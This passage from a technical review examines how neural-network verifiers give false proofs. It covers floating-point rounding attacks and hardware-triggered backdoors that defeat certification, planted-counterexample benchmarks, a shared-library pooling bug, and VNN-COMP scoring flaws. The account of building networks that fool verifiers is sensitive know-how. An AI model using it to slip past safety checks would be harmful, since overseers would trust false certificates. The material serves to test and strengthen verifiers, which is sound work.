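| Verifier | Small network | Backdoored MNIST classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct | Not supported |
| Neurify | Wrong when the input could change by more than about 0.85 | "Safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Wrong after a small change to the network | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, unknown for 800 |
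| RefinePoly | Not tested | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided for the rest |

Zombori and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They used the public code without tuning it, and Neurify produced infinite and invalid numbers that may point to a programming fault. The RefinePoly result is the most surprising, because the method builds on DeepPoly, whose developers claim it accounts for rounding. The error may come from the mixed-integer solver that RefinePoly adds. All these results are for software available by 2021, so they don't establish that current versions would accept the same networks.

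Szász and colleagues later designed a backdoor triggered by the computing environment itself. Murray describes it as responding to details such as the order of summation or the numerical precision. The four-number sum shows how this is possible. A unit that computes 2 minus the sum gives 0 in exact arithmetic but 2 on a machine that adds in pairs, so later layers could use it as a switch. An exact proof would not detect the switch because it is never on in exact arithmetic. A test on different hardware from the customer's could also miss it.

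### Ordinary networks at ordinary distances

In the attacks on MIPVerify, both the verifier and the network rounded, so either could contribute to the error. Murray isolated the network's rounding by attacking a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the running network.

The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L for the lead and certifies an image if the lead is greater than Lε. Since Lε usually overestimates the true change in the lead, Murray asked whether the overestimate was large enough to cover rounding errors.

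For each of three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray collected 30 counterexamples in which the certifier guaranteed that the class would stay the same within some distance of an input, but the network gave a different class within that distance when run. These distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas researchers normally certify these networks at distances of 0.141 to 0.3. With 16-bit arithmetic, the distances rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

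Murray then searched around real test images at the normal distances and found no counterexamples for the ordinary networks. The search was not exhaustive, but the result makes sense because the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed by a wide margin.

Murray removed that safety by adding 10⁶ to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusting the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the outputs and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁶ are about 0.06 apart, so the running network loses much of the detail in the hidden layer's output. Murray made similar changes to the other two networks.

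| Dataset | Certified distance | False certificates found, original network | False certificates found, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other networks lost less than two percentage points. The counts are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some counterexamples. Random changes of one part in a billion, as in Zombori and colleagues' defence, would probably not help here because the large biases would remain.

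These results suggest that rounding is a minor risk for ordinary trained classifiers at normal distances. But that depends on the size of the weights and biases, which a verifier using real arithmetic doesn't check for rounding risk. In a learner–verifier pipeline, the learner often supplies the weights, which gives it the same control these attackers had. Training is unlikely to produce a disguised switch by accident, but a pipeline that relies on this is still trusting its learner.

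### Outward rounding and its cost

A verifier can protect its calculations with outward rounding. It stores each quantity as a range, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 becomes the range from 10⁸ to 10⁸ + 8. Subtracting 10⁸ leaves the range from 0 to 8, which contains both the true answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

Outward rounding in the verifier doesn't automatically cover the running network. A verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1, which is correct over the real numbers, while a network that adds first outputs 0. Outward rounding covers an implementation if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and precision. To cover other orders, the verifier needs a wider error allowance. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs apply to. For example, a proof for ordinary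 sums of products may not hold for Winograd convolution.

Murray mentions PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, as a tool that uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding. He presents this as a remedy for rounding in the verifier's own calculations, and doesn't list PyRAT among the verifiers that are sound for the network's floating-point execution. Outward rounding alone therefore doesn't show that a PyRAT proof holds on every machine.

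Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies an image only if

lead − Lε − E > 0,

where E covers the rounding error at the image itself and the largest possible error anywhere within distance ε. The allowance is needed because no Lipschitz constant can describe a rounded network, whose output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

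To calculate E, Murray bounds the error of each layer and how much later layers can amplify it. When a unit adds 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. This bound holds for any order of addition if nothing overflows and the hardware follows the standard rounding rules, but it doesn't cover merged operations or specialised low-precision chips. If the absolute values sum to one million, the bound is about 60, which is why the method certifies nothing for the deliberately altered networks.

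The cost of this allowance varies widely. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's analysis on a GPU, and measured the share of test images that each tool both certified and classified correctly:

| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
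| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

The two tools certify regions of different shapes, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns for the same tool. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. Murray's 32-bit figures use extra measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. Without them, his CIFAR-10 result falls to 16.96%. With 64-bit arithmetic throughout, neither tool lost any certificates. For networks of this size, deploying in 64-bit arithmetic would let the proof account for rounding with far fewer lost certificates, though it would slow down the network.

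An easier precaution is to verify a slightly larger region than the one claimed, such as ε = 0.1 for a claim about ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because an attacker can make the rounding error larger than any fixed safety margin.

They also suggest removing the uncertainty through quantisation, which restricts weights and activations to evenly spaced values. Suppose every exact output is a multiple of 0.01 and no implementation can be wrong by more than 0.001. If a machine computes 0.2507, the exact output must be 0.25, so rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer on any machine. The network has to be trained to work with these restricted values, which may reduce its accuracy.

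### Lyapunov and barrier checks

All the attacks described here targeted classifiers, so we can only infer whether learned Lyapunov functions are more exposed. There are reasons to expect greater exposure near the equilibrium, where the required decrease shrinks to zero.

Suppose a pipeline computes V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0), where φ(x) = 10 + x². Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so if x is within about 0.0007 of 0, φ(x) rounds to 10 and the computed V is 0. Suppose the system multiplies x by 1.1 in this region and converges towards the region from elsewhere. At x = 0.0005, the true V rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, but both values round to 0, so the decrease condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 and passes.

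A separate check that V is positive would fail at that point, but a pipeline may skip this check if the formula for V guarantees positivity over the real numbers. The rounding error would then have much the same effect as leaving a small ball around the equilibrium unchecked. V is quadratic, so an error of only 5 × 10⁻⁷ in V corresponds to a distance of 7 × 10⁻⁴ from the equilibrium. In 64-bit arithmetic, the distance falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Computing x² directly would avoid the problem, since its rounding error shrinks along with x².

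In practice, a verifier is more likely to reject a valid certificate near the equilibrium than to accept a false one, because loose bounds fail when the margin is tiny. CROWN, for example, rejected all the darkened images. The linearisation method described earlier also helps with this problem.

Barrier functions are less exposed to this problem. A barrier function B must be strictly decreasing along trajectories wherever it equals 0, so it can't be 0 at an equilibrium, where the state doesn't change. If the set where B = 0 is closed and bounded and B's rate of change is continuous, that rate stays below some fixed negative number on the whole set. That number could still be close enough to 0 for rounding to matter.

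Searching for the largest certified region may create another weak point, further from the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues' bisection for ρ ends close to the point where verification fails, much as Jia and Rinard's darkening of an image did. If verification fails there because the true conditions stop holding, and not because the verifier's bounds are loose, the final certificate has almost no margin at some state. Certifying a somewhat smaller ρ would make an accidental failure less likely, but only a bound on the rounding error could rule it out.

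## Controlled tests of verifiers with known answers

Besides rounding, an ordinary programming mistake, such as a wrong bound for one type of layer, can cause a verifier to return a false UNSAT. Researchers can look for such mistakes by giving the verifier problems whose answers they already know. If it proves a claim they know to be false, it is unsound. The absence of mistakes is weaker evidence that the verifier is sound, especially if it proved few claims.

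### Why agreement between verifiers is not enough

On most benchmark problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so developers compare verifiers with each other. If one returns SAT and another UNSAT, the disagreement is easy to settle because a SAT answer comes with a counterexample. *DelBugV* (2023) describes running the network on the claimed counterexample. If the output violates the property, the verifier that returned UNSAT is faulty; otherwise, the one that returned SAT is. DelBugV then shrinks the network, because verifier bugs are easier to trace in small networks.

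This procedure can't start when no verifier returns SAT. If one verifier returns UNSAT on a hard problem and all the others time out, it may be the best of them, or it may have missed a violation that nobody's search can find. If several return UNSAT, they may all contain the same error.

The 2026 neural network verification competition included 200 robustness problems for vision transformers, a type of image classifier. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the problems for which a gradient search found a counterexample, and they warn that the set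 may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In 2023, a tool called Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in the competition's vision transformer benchmark, and those results turned out to be unsound.

### Planting a counterexample and hiding it

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built the networks in *SoundnessBench* to contain counterexamples known only to the testers. The counterexamples must be hard to find because verifiers usually run a quick search before attempting a proof. If the search finds one, the verifier correctly returns SAT and its proof code never runs.

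Each problem concerns the robustness of a classifier with two classes. The original input is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1 with a random label, and each number may change by up to ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. Zhou and colleagues made 20 problems for every network and planted a counterexample in 10 of them. They placed each counterexample by changing every number in the original input by 98% to 100% of ε in a random direction, so it lies near a corner of the permitted region. The other 10 problems prevent developers from assuming that every claim is false.

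Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- **Counterexample loss.** At each planted point, the loss is max(0, s − w + 0.01), where s is the score of the correct class and w the score of the wrong one. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
- **Robustness loss.** In each of 5,000 rounds, an attack searches for changes that make the network misclassify any of the 20 inputs, and training corrects the network at the points it finds.

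The losses conflict because the planted point lies inside the region where the robustness loss trains the network to predict the correct class. To get around this, Zhou and colleagues capped the lead at 0.01, which helps because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. They also trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds instead of only the newest, since correcting the network at a new point often undid an earlier correction. In tests on one architecture, networks trained without the cap kept an average of 0 to 1.2 of their 10 hidden counterexamples, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. Networks trained on only the newest attack kept none.

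The printed formula takes the correct class's score at the original input rather than at the planted point, which is probably a misprint. This doesn't affect the answers, because Zhou and colleagues ran each trained network on its planted points and kept only the points it misclassified.

They then tried to find the counterexamples themselves, using projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a collection of several attack methods. PGD repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead, and puts it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. They ran 5,000 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 random starting points. They discarded a planted counterexample if any of these attacks found a counterexample in its region. Of the 260 they had planted in 26 networks, 206 remained, with none left in one network.

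The surviving counterexamples lie in very thin misclassified regions. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 and 0.00073, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

### False proofs by three of the four verifiers tested

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits on activations (such as whether a ReLU is on or off) and one that splits the input range. They used the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou. In the table, "channels" is the number of values at each position of a 5 × 5 input.

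| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, activations / inputs | NeuralSAT, activations / inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 1 channel | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 1 channel | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
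| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| **All networks** | **206** | **10 / 7** | **10 / 4** | **29** |

Zhou and colleagues report these results as percentages, which can mislead because some of the samples are small. The 100% for the first average-pooling network comes from a single problem. For Marabou 2023, the 90% and 100% on the two transformers and the 100% on the Tanh network each come from ten problems.

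PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no false proofs, but they were tested on only 186 of the planted counterexamples because they don't support the transformers. They also proved very little on the networks where the other tools failed. Neither proved any of the 40 average-pooling problems or 20 Tanh problems that had no planted counterexample. A verifier that always returns "unknown" would also give no false proofs, so their absence is evidence of soundness only where the verifier proves other problems. α,β-CROWN provides such evidence on the simplest convolutional networks, where it proved 35% to 45% of the problems without planted counterexamples, depending on the mode, and none of the problems with them.

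An unsound verifier can look like the best one. Marabou 2023 reported proofs for all 20 ordinary transformer problems and half of the ordinary Tanh problems, while no other tool proved any. It would have led on both sets if the benchmark had contained no planted counterexamples.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated some α,β-CROWN runs with five random seeds, and the false proofs recurred every time. The details of this check are unclear. Its results include a 75% false-proof rate for a network that, according to the main results, has no hidden counterexamples, so either the label is wrong or the network had been retrained.

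### The average-pooling bug and shared code

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs to auto_LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute their bounds. The error was in how it handled average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each small window of values with its average. The library's code treated the stride, the distance the window moves between one average and the next, as always equal to the window's width. The two differed in Zhou and colleagues' networks, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning.

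A made-up example shows how this can happen without a crash. A network averages over five values in a row with a window of two and a stride of three, so it averages the first and second values, then the fourth and fifth. A program that assumes a stride of two averages the first and second, then the third and fourth. Both produce two numbers. If the first four values are 0 and the fifth can be anything from 0 to 1, the network's second average can reach 0.5, but the program computes it as 0. The program would therefore certify the false claim that this average stays below 0.4.

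The mistake could easily go unnoticed in ordinary use, because PyTorch sets the stride equal to the window's width by default. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the bug, and the fix went into both verifiers.

When they split on activations, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN both reported the same ten false statements as proved, even though they come from different universities and NeuralSAT organises its search differently, with techniques from solvers for logical formulas. Given those differences, someone might reasonably have treated the two verifiers as independent. Suppose two verifiers each wrongly accept 1 in 100 false claims. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 in 10,000. If all the errors come from a shared library, both will be wrong about the same 1 in 100, so the second verifier will catch none of the first one's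 errors.

Verifiers often share code. SuperSimple, the basic entrant in the 2026 competition, also builds on auto_LiRPA, and at least 6 of the 13 entrants can call the commercial solver Gurobi. Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs came from the way it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the cause remained unknown. Marabou's 2024 version made no such errors on the Tanh network, but it also proved nothing there, so this doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem.

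A change in the competition's file format involves a similar trade-off. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the old version, every team wrote its own program to read the specifications, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 version comes with ready-made readers in several programming languages. These should remove the differences, but a bug in a shared reader would give every tool that uses it the same wrong problem, and comparing the tools' answers wouldn't reveal it.

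### Logical formulas turned into networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, gets its known answers from logic instead of training. Each problem starts from a random formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

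The network receives one number between 0 and 1 for each variable and has two outputs. An input counts as a violation if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. Ladner and colleagues describe what the outputs do and how many hidden units there are, and the following construction fits both:

1. For the clause "a or b or not c", one unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). With inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
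2. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. The second output is the sum of these differences, so it is at most 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

The second output is essential because the first can be 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms in any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit is 0 and the first output is 1. The second output is positive for this input, which rules the input out.

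A violation therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the correct verdicts are 50 SAT and 50 UNSAT. At every violation the second output is exactly 0, the largest value the specification permits. A verifier that treated "at most 0" as "below 0" would return UNSAT for all 100 networks and be wrong on 50 of them.

### Competition results on both test sets

The 2026 competition also used a new version of SoundnessBench, with 60 problems on two networks. Ladner and colleagues report the following results. "UNSAT" and "SAT" count answers that earned points, and a dash means the tool has no entry in the results.

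| Tool | SAT ReLU: UNSAT | SAT ReLU: SAT | SAT ReLU: penalties | SoundnessBench: UNSAT | SoundnessBench: SAT | SoundnessBench: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
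| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | – | – |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 | – | – | – |

A tool can receive a penalty for a false proof, but also for correctly returning SAT without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, for instance, blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. CORA's one penalty on SAT ReLU must concern a satisfiable formula, because CORA answered all 50 unsatisfiable ones correctly, but the mistake could be either a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample.

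SuperSimple's 31 correct UNSAT answers on SAT ReLU also look suspicious. It uses bound propagation without splitting cases. In the construction above, setting every variable to 0.5 makes the first output 1, and the usual linear bounds on each ReLU allow the second output to be 0 at that point, so these bounds can't exclude a violation for any formula, satisfiable or not. If the benchmark's networks work this way, SuperSimple had no valid proof for any of the 31 answers. In that case, whatever fault produced those answers could also have produced false proofs on satisfiable formulas, leading to some or all of its 14 penalties. One possible cause is rounding. The lower bound on the second output should be exactly 0, and an error that makes it slightly positive would appear to exclude every violation. Ladner and colleagues don't give a cause.

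On SoundnessBench, SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. A counterexample is hidden only from the methods its designers tried. A stronger search can find it, and the instance then tests search ability rather than soundness. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether each new attack adopted by a verifier finds the planted counterexamples and, if it does, using that attack in training to produce better-hidden ones.

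The competition also made little use of the known answers. It counted a proof as wrong only if some tool produced a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list using known answers in the scoring as an idea for future years. A tool that claimed to have proved a property that had a planted counterexample would have earned 10 points if no tool found that counterexample. On SAT ReLU this made no difference, because several tools solved all 50 satisfiable problems. On SoundnessBench, five tools were each credited with 14 proofs, which means only that no competitor refuted them.

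### Consistency checks and fuzzing

Some tests of a verifier need no known answer. ACT includes one that Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui published in 2026. The test runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the network's internal values with the bounds that the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds exposes an error, even if the verifier's final claim is true.

This check would catch the pooling mistake in the five-value example with almost any random input. If the fifth value is 0.6, the second average is 0.3, but the computed range contains only 0. The check also identifies the faulty layer, whereas a planted counterexample shows only that there is an error somewhere.

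Random inputs are less likely to expose bounds that are too narrow but still plausible. Suppose a unit adds 25 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a bug halves its range from ±25 to ±12.5. Fewer than one random input in 50,000 will produce a sum outside the halved range, so a thousand samples would almost certainly miss the bug. Setting every input to 1 produces a sum of 25, which exposes it. This kind of check should include inputs chosen to push each value to its limits.

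Comparing values with bounds also can't detect that a verifier failed to check part of the problem. If branch-and-bound drops one piece of the input region, its bounds on all the other pieces may still be correct. To catch this, the test would have to record which pieces the verifier closed and check that every sampled input belongs to one of them.

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. ACT's fuzzer varies the inputs to a network and checks whether the network violates its property, so it mainly tests the network. Testing the verifier requires varying the network or the specification instead, while keeping the correct verdict known or unchanged.

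ReluSplitter, which supplied another set of problems for the 2026 competition, could be used to test verifiers, although it was designed to make problems harder. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but leaves the verifier with more undecided ReLUs. For example, if the input z to a ReLU is always positive, that ReLU can be replaced with ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t, which also equals z. If t lies within the range of z, each new ReLU may be on or off. The correct verdict is the same for both networks, apart from borderline cases where rounding matters, so a verifier that returns SAT for one and UNSAT for the other is wrong about at least one of them, even if the correct verdict is unknown.

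### How large a bug can go unnoticed

Zhou and colleagues also checked their test by putting deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running both verifiers in input-splitting mode on four convolutional networks.

One bug reduced ε and narrowed the bounds on the network's intermediate values by a chosen fraction. False proofs appeared only once that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. A verifier whose ranges were all 20% too narrow would therefore have passed on all four networks.

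The other bug randomly discarded some of the new pieces at every step of branch-and-bound. The first false proof appeared only when 38% to 45% of them were lost, so a verifier that discarded a third would have passed too. This is probably because of timeouts. With a third of the new pieces lost, each piece split in two still leaves 1.33 on average, so the number of open pieces keeps growing and the verifier runs out of time before it can report a proof.

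Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark reveals sufficiently large bugs, but they are also evidence that it can miss very serious ones. To expose a smaller bug, a test needs false claims that a correct verifier nearly proves, so that a slight error is enough to complete the proof.

The benchmarks are also limited in the networks they cover. The original SoundnessBench networks have between 10 and 75 inputs and use nine architectures with three activation functions. SAT ReLU has only fully connected networks with one hidden layer. The competition version of SoundnessBench has larger networks, but they use only fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs and operations that rearrange values. It contains no average pooling, so it could not have revealed the auto_LiRPA bug that the original benchmark exposed.

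None of these networks contains the sines and cosines that α,β-CROWN must bound when it checks Yang and colleagues' Lyapunov conditions, so a perfect score on both sets would provide no direct evidence that it bounds them correctly.

Good coverage matters more when a language model has also written the verifier, as with Vibecheck, which came second in the competition. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It received no penalties on either test set, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that it is sound.

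### Proving the bounding rules

Testing can never cover every case, because a rule for bounding a layer is sound only if it gives correct bounds for every set of values it might receive, and there are infinitely many such sets. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that this makes computing the soundness condition directly infeasible. The system in that paper generates candidate rules and uses a solver to look for violations. It uses any counterexamples to measure how far a candidate is from being sound, and a separate component tries to repair the candidate.

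*ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing bounding rules that a program can check. The paper tests this checker on rules from existing verifiers with random bugs inserted, such as a plus changed to a minus, a maximum to a minimum, or a lower bound to an upper one. The checker detected the bugs for every type of operation, usually in less than a second for the simplest types. Because it examines the rule itself, these results avoid the weakness of the seeded-bug tests on SoundnessBench, which reveal a bug only if it leads to a false proof of some network's property.

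*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes ProveSound, a procedure that tries to prove that rules written in this language are sound. If the proof fails, ProveSound returns values that describe a concrete network on which the rule gives wrong bounds.

Such a proof covers the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, but not the faster code that a verifier runs or the search that decides which pieces to examine. It could therefore have missed the pooling bug. A rule for windows whose stride equals their width can be sound, but auto_LiRPA assumed the two were equal in layers where they weren't.

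## Wrong verdicts in the VNN-COMP competition, 2021 to 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Research groups submit their verifiers, and the organisers run them all on the same problems, on rented computers of equal cost. The results cover far more problems than the attack experiments did, and most of those problems come from people who wanted a useful benchmark rather than to make a particular tool fail. However, a false proof is recorded as false only if another competitor happens to refute it.

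### How the contest scores an answer

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and an inconclusive one scores 0. The organisers raised the penalty to 150 points in 2023, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023).

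When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If it does, it earns 10 points and every tool that claimed a proof loses 150. If it doesn't, it loses 150. If no tool reports a violation, every claimed proof earns 10 points, whether or not the claim is true. The number of false proofs that the contest exposes is therefore a lower bound on the number that tools produced.

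How far the true number exceeds that bound depends on the benchmark. About 18% of the problems in the CIFAR-100 image benchmark have known counterexamples and were deliberately kept because they might expose unsound tools. The vision transformer benchmark contains almost no such problems, so a false proof there is very unlikely to be penalized.

The penalty is also milder than it looks, because the organisers count a negative total on a benchmark as 0. They scale each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, then add up the results. In 2023, NeuralSAT lost 5,250 points on a benchmark of traffic signs but scored 0 there, the same as a tool that had not entered. Once a tool's total on a benchmark is well below zero, further false proofs don't lower its score. A single mistake by a strong tool can have a larger effect. In 2026, one penalty on SoundnessBench reduced α,β-CROWN's score there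 from 100 to 83.

### From votes to counterexamples

In 2021, the organisers judged disagreements by comparing the tools' answers. One method was to take a majority vote, and another was to look for a single tool whose answer differed from all the others.

Both methods treat agreement as evidence of correctness, which is risky when tools share code. The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA caused α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce the same false proofs. If a third tool had found the violation, it would have been outvoted two to one and would have been the odd one out.

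A valid counterexample proves that a property is violated, however many tools report that it holds. In 2022 the organisers introduced a standard format for counterexamples, which lets a script check them. Running a network on one input still takes little computation as problems get harder. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022.

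### Marabou's 200 proofs

The contest's best-known failure came in 2023, and the scoring did not detect it. The vision transformer benchmark contained 200 robustness problems. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of them and Marabou reported proofs for all 200, so Marabou scored 100 on the benchmark and α,β-CROWN scored 39.5.

Those 100 points put Marabou in second place, with 594.1 points to PyRAT's 585.5 and NeuralSAT's 547.0. Without the transformer benchmark, Marabou would have had 494.1 points and come fourth. The 200 results made up 43% of the proofs for which Marabou earned points that year.

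After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results on this benchmark were unsound. The networks multiply some of their internal values and apply softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Marabou computed bounds and then gave Gurobi a set of constraints describing a violation. Gurobi returns "infeasible" if no values satisfy all the constraints, and Marabou counted that result as a proof. Brix and colleagues explain that Gurobi could return "infeasible" even on problems where a counterexample was expected.

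A developer can easily test for some faults of this kind by removing the constraint that describes the violation and fixing the input to an ordinary image. The remaining constraints only describe the network processing that image, so they must have a solution. If Gurobi still returns "infeasible", either the encoding or the solver is wrong. The test would miss a fault that appears only when the violation constraint is present.

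Marabou does not appear in the 2023 table of incorrect results, because no tool produced a counterexample to any of the 200 claims. Many of the claims are probably true. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 problems, so if its proofs are sound, Marabou was right about at least those 123. Marabou's verdicts were still not evidence that the claims were true, because it could have reached the same verdict for a false claim. The contest compares answers, so it can't detect a faulty proof of a true claim.

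The 2024 report repeats the warning about Marabou, which did not enter the transformer benchmark that year. Counterexamples planted by Zhou and colleagues later showed that Marabou's 2023 version reports false claims about transformers as proven.

### Penalties that are not false proofs

The 2023 table, headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, lists 35 penalties each for NeuralSAT and NNV and one for α,β-CROWN. As on SAT ReLU, a penalty can mean either a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. In a learner–verifier loop, a false proof could get a false certificate accepted, while an unsupported violation would usually just lead to another round of training.

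The table doesn't separate false proofs from violations that a tool claimed but failed to demonstrate, but the results for each benchmark sometimes do. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks that perform tasks inside computer systems, NNV received eight penalties. No tool except NNV had a valid counterexample there, so NNV couldn't have lost points for a false proof, and all eight must be for violations it failed to demonstrate.

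NNV's other 27 penalties came from networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Five other tools each found 27 violations on these networks, while NNV earned no points for finding any. Faulty counterexamples are the more likely cause, since NNV searches for violations by simulation before it attempts a proof, but the totals don't rule out false proofs.

According to a footnote in the report, all 35 of NeuralSAT's penalties came from incorrectly parsed constraints in the nn4sys benchmark. But the detailed results list all 35 under the traffic sign benchmark, so the footnote probably names the wrong one. If its explanation is otherwise right, these were encoding errors, meaning that NeuralSAT's solver received a different problem from the one in the specification.

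The table also leaves out benchmarks that did not count towards the 2023 score, where NNV received another 55 penalties and α,β-CROWN another three. Of NNV's 55, 41 came from an object-detection benchmark where no tool had a valid counterexample, so those 41 were also unsupported claims of violation.

Even a correct counterexample could count as a mistake under one reading of the rules. Tools were supposed to report both the input and the network's output, but some left out the output and others gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation. The rules did not make clear how to treat these cases, so the organisers ignored the reported outputs and ran the network on each input themselves. They also published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.

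| Tool | Official score, 2023 | Score with output penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 830.9 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 531.6 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 276.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 469.6 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 441.9 |
| NNV | 176.4 | 176.4 |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 100.0 |

PyRAT would have lost more than half its score and dropped from third place to fifth, although none of its proofs had changed. The same ambiguity remained a year later. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) again ignored the reported outputs in the official ranking and added an alternative ranking that counts these faults as wrong answers.

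### Counterexamples at the edge of validity

Checking a counterexample requires running the network, and the output can vary slightly between machines. Suppose a violation requires an output of at least 1. One processor might compute 1.0000001 and another 0.9999999 for the same input. In 2025, the organisers encountered counterexamples that were valid on some hardware but not on others, and they considered two criteria for accepting them. The choice affected the ranking. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks NNV fifth and nnenum sixth in the official results, but the two swap places under the alternative scoring.

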